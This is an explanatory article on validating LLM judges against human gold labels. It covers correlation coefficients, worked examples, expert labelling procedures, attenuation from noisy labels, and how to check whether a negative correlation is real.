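# Validating LLM judges against human labels, and what a negative correlation means

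## What an LLM judge does and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to score, label or compare the outputs of other models. Developers use judges to compare versions of a product, pick the best of several drafts, and provide feedback for training other models. Before trusting a judge, a careful team has people grade a sample of the same outputs and measures how closely the two sets of grades agree. The human grades treated as correct in this test are called gold labels. On many tasks the agreement is good. But teams often grade several qualities separately, such as fluency, accuracy or feasibility, and on some of these dimensions the correlation between the judge's grades and people's grades is zero or negative. This happens most often on hard dimensions, which take specialist knowledge to grade or on which qualified people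 often disagree.

A judge prompt can be very short. One that asks for a feasibility score might read:

> Below are a research question and a proposed study. Rate the feasibility of the study from 1 to 5. 1: no competent team could carry it out. 3: a team could carry it out after major changes. 5: a team could carry it out as written. Give your reasons in two sentences, then put the score alone on the last line.

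The sentences that define scores of 1, 3 and 5 are the rubric. This is pointwise grading, because the judge sees one output at a time. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds listwise grading, in which the judge orders three or more outputs at once.

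Pairwise grading scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared. Pointwise grading scales better but can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both formats, along with a variant that adds a reference solution to the prompt. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer to be correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

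### Prompted judges, fine-tuned judges and reward models

A critic model is any model that assesses another model's output. The most familiar kind is the prompted judge, a general-purpose model given instructions. Changing what it grades takes only a new prompt, but its judgments are sensitive to the prompt's wording and the order of the answers.

A fine-tuned judge is a model trained further on examples of grading. Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Vicuna-13B, on 20,000 votes by chatbot users. Before this training, the model gave the same verdict at most 16% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped. Afterwards, it did so 65% of the time. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) tested four fine-tuned judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus) and concluded that they could not serve as a general substitute for GPT-4, then a leading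 model. Some critic models write criticism as well as giving a score. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues used human labels to train models to describe the flaws in a summary and to answer yes or no on whether it had any. The probability the model assigned to "yes" served as a score.

A reward model drops the written verdict. It maps a question and an answer to a single number, and it learns that mapping from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Training usually pushes up the probability

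$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(q,a)-R(q,b))}}$$

where $R(q,a)$ is the reward for answer $a$ to question $q$. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding ten to every reward would change nothing. The level of a reward therefore has no meaning of its own. As *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out, a reward model usually gives no explanation, and its training data fix its criteria; nobody can correct it by rewriting a rubric. To get a pairwise verdict from one, a tester scores each answer alone and takes the higher, which is how *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges, handles them.

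The same looseness can affect judges that write out their reasoning. *J1* (2025) trained a pointwise judge by reinforcement learning and rewarded it whenever its scores put two answers in the same order as the gold label. This reward teaches the judge to order answers, but not whether a decent answer deserves a 4 or a 7.

### Why judges need gold labels

LLM judges have become common because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues paid their annotators about $35 an hour, and each new model version produces new answers to grade. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation and found LLM judges in 46% of those from 2025, compared with 43% for human evaluation. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, only 254 compared it with human judgments. In the 70 papers that the team read by hand, the typical correlation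 was moderately high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, so good agreement on overall quality doesn't show that a judge agrees with people on each dimension.

Giving the same answer twice doesn't show that a judge's scores are valid. Repeatability is a form of reliability, the extent to which repeated or independent ratings of the same items agree. Validity is the extent to which a score measures the quality it is meant to measure, and a judge can have one without the other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found an extreme case among 21 judges: Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on a repeatability scale with a maximum of 1, yet its choice between two answers depended heavily on which came first, with a split about 19 percentage points away from even.

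Much of the confidence in LLM judges comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to maths. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters on 85% of first-turn votes, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. Including ties, agreement was 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting.

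A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, partly because of arithmetic. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three voters. Easy comparisons also raised agreement, which ranged from about 70% when the models were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal.

The study was about general chat, and it did not test expert dimensions. Voters gave one overall verdict, in which accuracy, relevance and creativity were all mixed together, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The "experts" were mostly graduate students, without any matching of their field to the question. Later results give reason not to stretch the 85%. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the open model Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on 84% of MT-Bench votes and came fifth of 21. On JudgeBench,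 where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, it managed 66% and came second from last. (The best judge there, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 96%, so the task itself was well within reach of a 2026 model.)

### The coefficients

Validation studies report different measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of one field, lists nine in common use, and five of them matter most here. Below, $H_i$ is the human score for answer $i$, $J_i$ is the judge's score, and $n$ is the number of answers.

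**Pearson's $r$** measures how close the scores lie to a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (J_i-\bar J)(H_i-\bar H)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (J_i-\bar J)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (H_i-\bar H)^2}}$$

Subtracting the averages $\bar J$ and $\bar H$ removes any difference in overall level between the judge's scores and the human scores, and the denominator removes any difference in spread. Pearson's $r$ is also lower when the relationship between the two sets of scores isn't a straight line, even if both rank the answers in the same order. A single answer with extreme scores can largely determine $r$.

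**Spearman's $\rho$** is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the gap between the two ranks of answer $i$. It discards the distances between scores, so swapping two nearly equal answers costs as much as swapping two neighbours that are far apart in quality.

**Kendall's $\tau$** works on pairs of answers. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that judge and humans put in the same order, $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, and $N=n(n-1)/2$ the number of pairs altogether:

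$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{N}$$

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer that humans prefer, $A = C/N$. It ignores how much better one answer is than the other. WMT, a yearly machine-translation contest, evaluated automatic metrics with Spearman's $\rho$ from 2007 to 2013 and with Pearson's $r$ from 2014. Its organisers switched to pairwise accuracy in 2021, partly because outliers had distorted Pearson's $r$ (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*).

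**Cohen's $\kappa$** is for labels, such as pass and fail. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$ and corrects for the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The basic form of $\kappa$ ignores the order of the ratings. If people give a 5, a 4 from the judge counts as just as wrong as a 1, though weighted versions of $\kappa$ correct this.

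Kappa is also easy to misread. In *AdversaBench* (2026), two judges that looked for failures in model answers agreed on 87% of cases, yet $\kappa$ was −0.053. One judge had failed about 97% of the cases and the other 90%, so chance alone would have produced 87.3% agreement. There were too few passes to learn anything from, so the negative $\kappa$ does not suggest that the judges had opposite standards.

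On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found raw agreement of about 85% but a $\kappa$ of about 0.48. They attributed the gap to chance, which explains only part of it. With three possible verdicts and $p_e$ near one third, 85% agreement would give a $\kappa$ of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out. At that $p_e$, a $\kappa$ of 0.48 corresponds to roughly 65% agreement, very close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties counted.

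### Five answers, worked through

Suppose people rank five answers to the same question from best to worst, and a judge ranks the same five.

| Answer | Human rank | Judge rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| W | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squared gaps add up to 38, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 38)/(5 \times 24) = -0.9$. Of the ten pairs, the judge and the humans agree on one, that V is better than W, and disagree on the other nine. Kendall's $\tau$ is therefore $(1-9)/10 = -0.8$, and pairwise accuracy is 10%.

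The last two numbers carry the same information. When there are no ties, every pair that is not in the same order is in the opposite order, so $D = N - C$, and

$$\tau=\frac{C-(N-C)}{N}=\frac{2C}{N}-1=2A-1$$

An accuracy of 10% is a $\tau$ of −0.8, and 85% is a $\tau$ of 0.7. An accuracy of 45%, which looks like a judge slightly below par, is a $\tau$ of −0.1. So accuracy below 50% is a negative correlation in other units, even when the paper that reports it never uses the word. (Spearman's $\rho$ has no such exact conversion. It nearly always has the same sign as $\tau$, but close to zero the two can differ.)

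The conversion depends on how the study scored the judge. Some studies show the judge each pair in both orders and give credit only if it is right both times. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) scores its 502 two-choice questions this way. Random guessing then gets 25%, so a score of 40% is better than chance. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 0%.

The formula also fails when there are ties, which are common with LLM judges because they tend to use only a few whole-number scores. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that a GPT-4 metric for translations tied between 47% and 70% of pairs, depending on the language. If a judge ties 60% of pairs, gets 30% right and gets 10% wrong, counting ties as errors gives it an accuracy of 30%, even though it is right three times as often as it is wrong and $(C-D)/N$ is +0.2. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a version of accuracy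 that gives credit when the judge and humans both call a tie. Readers need to know the chance level for whichever version a study uses.

Outliers can hide a reversal altogether. If we treat the ranks in the table as scores on an open-ended scale, Pearson's $r$ is also −0.9. Adding a sixth answer that both the judge and the humans score 100 raises $r$ to more than 0.99. Kendall's $\tau$ stays negative, at −0.2, because the judge still orders nine of the fifteen pairs backwards.

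### What correlation cannot see

A judge that adds two points to every human score correlates perfectly with the human scores. The formulas for $r$, $\rho$, $\tau$ and pairwise accuracy all ignore the overall level, so none of these measures changes when a judge scores every response too high by the same amount. *Beyond Recall* (2026) found that judges built on Google's Gemini scored responses about one point higher on average than its five main judges, although the rankings matched. The extra point is harmless when the task is to pick the better of two drafts, but if a draft ships whenever it scores 4 or more, such a judge lets through drafts that people would have stopped.

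*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports correlations along with two simple measures of what correlation misses. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the human's, and the signed bias is the average gap with its sign kept.

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |J_i-H_i| \qquad \text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (J_i-H_i)$$

They have limitations too. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) warns that a judge can have a low error and still fail to tell good work from poor. Three hypothetical judges illustrate how much the measures can differ. Each judge scores the same five answers, which people have given 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points out of ten.

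| Judge's scores | $r$ and $\rho$ | $\tau$ | Pairwise accuracy | $\kappa$ | MAE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 1 | 100% | −0.14 | 2 | +2 |
| Constant: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | 0 | 0% (ties as errors) | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Reversed: 4, 5, 3, 2, 1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 10% | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |

The constant judge has the smallest error but is useless for ranking. The reversed judge has no bias because it overrates weak answers as much as it underrates strong ones. The only judge with a negative $\kappa$ ranks the answers perfectly, but its $\kappa$ is negative because it never gives exactly the human score. A negative $\kappa$ on a numerical scale is therefore poor evidence of a reversed ranking. Computing $\rho$ or $\tau$ on the same scores would show whether the ranking is reversed.

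### Positive, zero and negative

A positive rank correlation means the judge tends to give higher scores to the answers people rate higher. How strong the correlation needs to be depends on how the judge will be used. The human labels may also be unreliable, which would limit the correlation any judge could reach.

A correlation of zero usually means that knowing the judge's ranking doesn't help predict the human one. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of Russian-language models, found essentially no association between expert ratings and the scores of M-Prometheus-14B, a fine-tuned judge. Using such a judge to choose among drafts would be about as good as choosing at random. However, these coefficients only measure whether the judge's scores consistently rise or fall as human ratings rise, so a judge that gives low scores to both the weakest and the strongest answers could have a correlation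 near zero even though it follows a regular rule.

A negative correlation, which some studies of expert tasks have reported, means that the judge tends to prefer answers that people rate worse. In the five-answer example, the judge ranks Z first and people rank it last. A random pick would fall, on average, in the middle of the human ranking, so a developer who lets this judge choose does worse than one who picks at random. Averaging repeated runs, the usual remedy for a noisy judge, does not help, because it reduces random error but leaves the order reversed. Generating more drafts for the judge to choose from would usually make the result even worse, because a larger pool gives it more chances to pick something that people dislike.

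## Collecting human labels that can test a judge

A good judge can still correlate poorly with its gold labels if the labellers disagreed with one another or graded something other than the intended quality. These problems are much easier to prevent during labelling than to fix afterwards.

### Choosing the labellers and the procedure

Hard dimensions need expert annotators, because lay people tend to grade what they can see, such as clarity or a confident tone. The choice of annotators can greatly change the measured correlation. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. For the seven judge models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation with human estimates of summary quality was 0.41 using all eight raters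 and 0.69 using only the experts, on the same summaries.

Expert labels are expensive. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) selected 47 business specialists through CV checks and interviews, and had two from the relevant field grade each answer to its 413 executive decision tasks. Grading six models' answers to a single task took about five hours. Many studies compromise, as *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) did by using three senior law students trained in human rights law and supervised by an expert.

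The next choice is how many people label each item. One label is cheapest, but it gives no way to tell how reliable the labels are, so at least part of the sample needs two or more independent ratings. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) put the reliability of one person's ratings at only 0.49 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, although the averaged ratings were acceptable. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much averaging helps:

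$$R_k=\frac{k\,R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

Here $R_1$ is the reliability of a single rater and $R_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ raters. If $R_1$ is 0.5, $R_2$ is 0.67 and $R_3$ is 0.75. Extra raters add little when people already agree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the ratings of nine annotators had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. One or two annotators would have been enough, and noisy labels could not explain the judges' errors.

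The labelled items should be a random sample of what the judge will grade. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 labelled items per condition, though the number needed depends on the size of the correlation. It also recommends tuning the judge on separate data. A developer who rewrites the judge's prompt until it fits the test labels will overestimate how well it works on other items.

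Annotators should grade before they see the judge's verdict. People who see a score first tend to stay close to it, which is called anchoring. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually followed it, even when it was wrong. Labels collected that way would overstate the judge's agreement with people. Annotators also shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, so Arnal and colleagues removed the models' names and shuffled the answers.

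Independent grading is harder, though, because it is difficult to sum up a long answer in one number and people often revise their criteria as they go. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls this revision criteria drift, after Shankar and colleagues (2024). A pilot round lets annotators settle the rubric before the real grading starts. Breaking the task into smaller checks may also help. Arnal and colleagues had experts score each answer on a general five-part rubric and on a checklist written for that task. The correlation between two experts was 0.29 on the rubric and 0.52 on the checklist.

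When annotators disagree, a team can average their scores, take a majority vote or have them discuss it, as in TASTE, a test built from pairs of AI safety research proposals. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked three experts to classify 15 business scenarios and settled differences on four of them in meetings with the research team. (They then recruited other people to check their judge, so that familiarity with the scenarios would not affect the ratings.) Meetings can fix misreadings, but they can also give the most senior person's opinion extra weight. The original, independent ratings are worth keeping, because a team can calculate reliability only from those.

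Sometimes raters disagree because no single label is right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) examined the effect of combining such ratings into one gold label. The usual validation methods could then pick a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen by methods that allow for more than one acceptable rating.

Finally, each dimension needs its own labels. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people with a panel of LLM judges on 300 samples of model behaviour. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Labels for guardedness alone would not have revealed the weak agreement on deference. Even with separate labels, people may not rate the dimensions independently. In the ratings that Arnal and colleagues collected, each rubric attribute correlated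 with the average of the others at between 0.63 and 0.82. Some of that is probably because better models are better at most things, and some may be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score.

### Human agreement as the benchmark

It makes no sense to demand near-perfect agreement from a judge when two experts agree only moderately, so the usual benchmark is the agreement between two people. This benchmark is easy to misuse because studies often compare the judge with an average of several people, which is easier to agree with than one person.

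In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026), about 80 trained raters scored recordings of people speaking English as a second language. The average correlation between two raters was 0.39, but the correlation between one rater and the consensus was 0.62. The second correlation is higher because averaging the raters' scores removes most of the noise from the consensus. A judge that correlates at 0.5 with the consensus would seem to beat humans if compared with the 0.39, but it would do worse than a typical rater, who correlates at 0.62.

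*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses two better benchmarks. The first is the level of a typical person, measured by correlating each rater with the average of all the others. The second is the highest correlation a perfect judge could be expected to reach, which is the square root of the reliability of the averaged ratings. For Uehara's raters, these levels were 0.62 and 0.99. Uehara's own scorer, which combined speech-timing measurements with an LLM's rating, reached 0.82, so it passed the fairer test of exceeding a typical rater's level.

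Ozturk Birim and colleagues make a less fair comparison. Sixteen practising managers and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated ten AI-written business decisions on four dimensions. The mean correlation between pairs of managers was 0.158, while the judge's correlation with the average of all 16 was 0.715. The researchers take this as evidence that the judge agrees with expert opinion more consistently than the experts agree with one another.

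Most of that gap comes from the averaging. With $R_1$ at 0.158, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 16 managers a reliability of about 0.75. A judge with a correlation of 0.715 with that average should have one of about 0.33 with a single manager:

$$0.715\times\sqrt{\frac{0.158}{0.75}}\approx 0.33$$

Likewise, one manager should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The fair comparisons are therefore 0.33 with 0.158, or 0.715 with 0.34. The judge's correlation is still higher, but by a factor of about two rather than the four and a half in the published figures.

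There are other reasons for caution about this judge. Each dimension had only ten decisions, and the correlations ranged from 0.915 for justification quality to 0.530 for actionability, which was not statistically significant. The managers scored nearly everything high, averaging 4.58 out of 5, which left little variation for ranking the decisions. The judge averaged 3.53 and was within one point of the managers' mean only 57.5% of the time, so its scores would be a poor guide to whether a manager would find a decision acceptable.

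Arnal and colleagues compared their judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with individual experts as well as with averages, which avoids the worst of this problem. The judge still did better than the experts:

| Comparison (Kendall's $\tau$) | Preference ranking | Rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Judge with one expert | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Judge with the experts' mean | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

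They nevertheless reject the conclusion that the judge represents expert opinion better than an expert does. They think the judge's more extreme scores inflated the correlation and did not reflect the subtler differences that experts saw. The judge's average rubric scores ranged from 2.72 for the worst model to 4.54 for the best, while the experts' averages ranged only from 3.04 to 4.14.

Extreme scores can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's $\tau$ depends only on order. Stretching a judge's scores away from the middle leaves it unchanged, apart from any effect on ties. A more likely explanation is that the judge put the six models in much the same order on every question. Each expert's ranking combines the general differences between the models with that expert's own reactions to particular answers. A judge that picks up only the general differences will agree with each expert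 fairly well, while the experts' individual reactions lower their agreement with each other. To test this, a researcher could rank the models in the same order on every question and calculate $\tau$ for that ranking. If $\tau$ were again about 0.5, the judge's result would show only that it can tell strong models from weak ones, which is of little use to someone choosing between two drafts from the same model.

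### What noisy labels do to a correlation

Classical test theory, the standard theory of measurement in psychology, treats every score as a true value plus a random error. Suppose the errors in the human scores and the judge's scores are unrelated to each other and to the true values. The errors then add nothing to the covariance between the two sets of scores, but they do make both sets more spread out. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads, it shrinks:

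$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{R_H\times R_J}$$

$R_H$ is the reliability of the human labels and $R_J$ that of the judge. This is the attenuation formula. If the true correlation is 0.8, the human reliability 0.3 and the judge's reliability 0.9, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = 0.8\times\sqrt{0.3\times 0.9}\approx 0.42$$

A good judge would look mediocre, and nearly all of the damage would come from the human side. More raters would recover much of the loss:

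| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The square root in the formula is always between 0 and 1, so random noise in the labels can pull a correlation towards zero but doesn't by itself make a positive correlation negative. In a small sample, the estimate may still be negative by chance. Noise also makes a real negative correlation look weaker than it is. With the reliabilities from the worked case, an observed correlation of −0.2 would correspond to a true one of about −0.38. Inconsistent annotators are therefore a reasonable explanation for a correlation near zero, but a poor one for a clearly negative correlation.

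The formula assumes random errors, so it doesn't apply when annotators share a bias, for example if they all give higher marks to long answers and the judge doesn't. Shared errors can even raise the measured reliability, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other. Estimating a judge's reliability from repeated runs has the same problem, because the judge can repeat its errors.

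The formula also helps with the human rights study. Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reason about recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the three law students graded how comprehensively it handled each step of the legal test. The students' agreement was only 0.09 on Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which, like Cohen's $\kappa$, corrects for chance. Three LLM judges graded the same responses and reached an $\alpha$ of 0.41 among themselves. Yet each judge's Spearman correlation with the students' average was weak: 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not valid, because they shared a standard that differed from the human one.

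These labels can't establish that, though it may be true. The low $\alpha$ doesn't mean that the students were careless. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and Raina and colleagues attribute the low figure to the narrow range of the scores, most of which were 4 or 5. The narrow range is also a problem for the judges, because they have only small differences at the top of the scale to predict. If an $\alpha$ of 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with that average. Against that limit, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable, while Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still low. The limit is rough, partly because $\alpha$ counts differences in strictness as disagreement and a correlation with the average largely ignores them. The labels would have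 been a better test if more of the responses had clearly differed in quality.

### What a single coefficient hides

A coefficient for the whole sample mixes easy items, on which people agree, with disputed ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, separated them. One of their datasets, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, and five people had labelled each item. Using Krippendorff's $\alpha$, the team compared agreement among the people with the agreement between the human majority and a judge, Claude 3 Sonnet:

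| MNLI items | Share of items | Human–human | Judge–majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four of five agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole sample, the judge seems as good as a person because of the disputed items, where the human majority is often due to chance. On the items that people found clear, the judge gave the wrong label 11% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in summary ratings and chatbot preferences. In their simulation, even a labeller that answered at random could appear to match people when enough of the human labels conflicted, through the same arithmetic that helped GPT-4 on MT-Bench.

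The human figure is 1.00 because the researchers selected only items on which all five people agreed, and a sixth person would probably disagree on a few of them. The judge's 11% is more informative than the gap between 1.00 and 0.83, because an error on an item that five people found clear is probably the judge's own. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of human agreement, using more than one type of coefficient and plotting the scores. A plot of one judge's coherence scores showed, as no coefficient would have, that it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although people's median score was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

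Splitting the items by human agreement still assumes that people and judges have trouble with the same ones. Cong and colleagues tested this on SummEval with 17 small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They fitted a statistical model, separately for people and for judges, that predicts each rating from four things:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score }c+1)}{P(\text{score }c)} = q_i - s_r - d_k - t_c$$

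In this equation $q_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $s_r$ is the strictness of rater $r$, $d_k$ is how hard it is to get high marks on dimension $k$, and $t_c$ is how hard it is to move from score $c$ to the next one. The average gap between actual and predicted ratings measures how hard a summary was to judge on that dimension, after allowing for its quality and the raters' strictness.

People's and judges' estimates correlated at 0.37 for quality but only 0.15 for difficulty. Part of that drop may be noise, because a measure built from leftover errors is unlikely to be very reliable, and the attenuation formula applies to it too. The differences between dimensions are harder to dismiss as noise. An item counted as hard if its gap was above the median for that group of raters. On consistency (whether the source article supports the summary's claims), 75% of items were hard for the judges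 and 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the judges and 57% for people. Checking facts against an article may be difficult for small models, and stronger models could show a different pattern.

Labelling a random sample is a better use of a team's budget than labelling only the items on which several judges disagree. In this study, many of the items that were hard for the judges were easy for people, and many that were hard for people were easy for the judges. A random sample includes both kinds. The items that are easy for people and hard for judges, about 23% of the total here, are especially useful because their human labels are dependable. Cong and colleagues could partly predict which items these were from features such as length and the number of digits, but not accurately enough to replace random sampling.

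### When the labels may be wrong and the judge right

A developer whose judge disagrees with the experts may reply that the experts are wrong, and this can be a fair objection. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that most validation studies rely on convergent validity, which is agreement with another measure that people already accept. If the accepted measure is bad, agreeing with it doesn't show that the judge is valid. The paper describes many ways the measure can be bad, including vague criteria, missing instructions and confusion about what expertise annotators need.

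Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, whose annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. Later researchers tested judges against those ratings with prompts that used other scales, showed one or two summaries at a time, and either redefined fluency or left it undefined. People and judges may therefore have been grading different things under the same name. This is no reason to trust the judges instead, since Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that LLM judges replace the criteria in their prompts with their own and mix up dimensions such as fluency and relevance.

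The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the labels or the judge are more accurate. Suppose the labels are correct for 80% of answer pairs, the judge is correct for 30%, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (24% of pairs) or both are wrong (14%), so the judge's measured accuracy is 38%. It would also be 38% if the judge were correct for 80% of pairs and the labels for 30%.

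*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the annotator, not its correctness, and gives a correction for when the annotators' error rates are known. In the example, if the labels are known to be right 80% of the time, the judge's true accuracy $a$ must satisfy $0.8a+0.2(1-a)=0.38$, which gives 30%. The correction requires independent errors, and someone still has to measure how often the annotators are wrong.

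One way to do this is blind adjudication. The team gives new experts pairs on which the labels and the judge disagree, and the experts choose the better answer without seeing either verdict. The team should also include some pairs on which the labels and the judge agree, in case both are wrong. In the example, the judge will be right in about 90% of the disputed pairs if the labels are usually wrong, but in only about 10% if the judge is usually wrong.

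A few cases in which the judge was right prove very little. When the labels are right 80% of the time and the judge 70%, the judge is still right in 37% of their disagreements, so good examples are easy to find. The new experts make mistakes too, which pulls the result towards an even split. If they are also right 80% of the time, they will side with this judge in about 42% of disputed pairs. Adjudication is therefore much better at identifying a reversed ranking than at deciding between two graders of similar quality.

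New experts may also share the old ones' prejudices, especially if they come from the same small field. A later outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion avoids this. For a feasibility score, the team could wait to see which studies other researchers managed to carry out, and check whether the human scores or the judge's scores predicted this better. Chehbouni and colleagues call this kind of evidence predictive validity. It takes a long time to collect, and it can be biased because a feasible study won't be carried out if nobody funds it.

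The outcome also has to depend on the quality that people graded. In the human rights study, the students' scores for comprehensiveness had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether the model predicted the court's ruling correctly. The court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a model could be right most of the time by always predicting one, however incomplete its reasoning. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the students graded badly.

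## Checking whether a negative correlation is real

Besides a reversed ranking, a negative correlation can come from scales that run in opposite directions, a calculation that mixes answers to different prompts, a sample that is too small, or answers that are too similar in quality. A team can check all four with the scores it already has. Scale direction comes first, because a mistake there makes the other results misleading.

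### Which way each scale runs

Suppose people rate the accuracy of four summaries at 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the judge counts 0, 1, 3 and 4 errors in them. The correlation is −1, although the judge and the people agree completely. Subtracting each of the judge's scores from any constant, such as 10, reverses the sign of the correlation without changing its size.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative correlation between human ratings and failure rates from an LLM judge. The benchmark tests how often chat assistants misuse what they remember about a user, either by bringing irrelevant memories into an answer or by deferring to the user's stored beliefs. The judge scored the responses, which gave each assistant a failure rate. Six people then compared eight of the models, and the team converted the 150 ratings into Elo scores, which rise when people prefer a model's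 responses. The correlation between Elo score and failure rate was −0.896 for irrelevant memories and −0.884 for deference. As the paper explains, these figures show strong agreement between the judge and the human raters, because a high Elo score is good and a high failure rate is bad. With success rates in place of failure rates, the correlations would have been +0.896 and +0.884.

Researchers can easily lose track of a scale's direction, even within one paper. The main text of *PersistBench* describes a three-point scale for helpful uses of memory, where 1 means the response used all the relevant memories and 3 means it used none. An appendix treats 3 as the best score and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 received it on 98% of samples. That model's failure rate was 2%, so the appendix probably describes the raw scores correctly. If so, anyone who followed the main text when correlating those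 scores with human ratings would get the wrong sign.

Sometimes a reader has to work out the direction from the data. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, five models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them on five ready-made metrics from Amazon Web Services, and people rated a sample of 60. Two of the metrics had mostly negative Spearman correlations with the human ratings:

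| Judge's metric | Accuracy | Nuance | Coherence | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | −0.68 | −0.53 | +0.26 | −0.53 |
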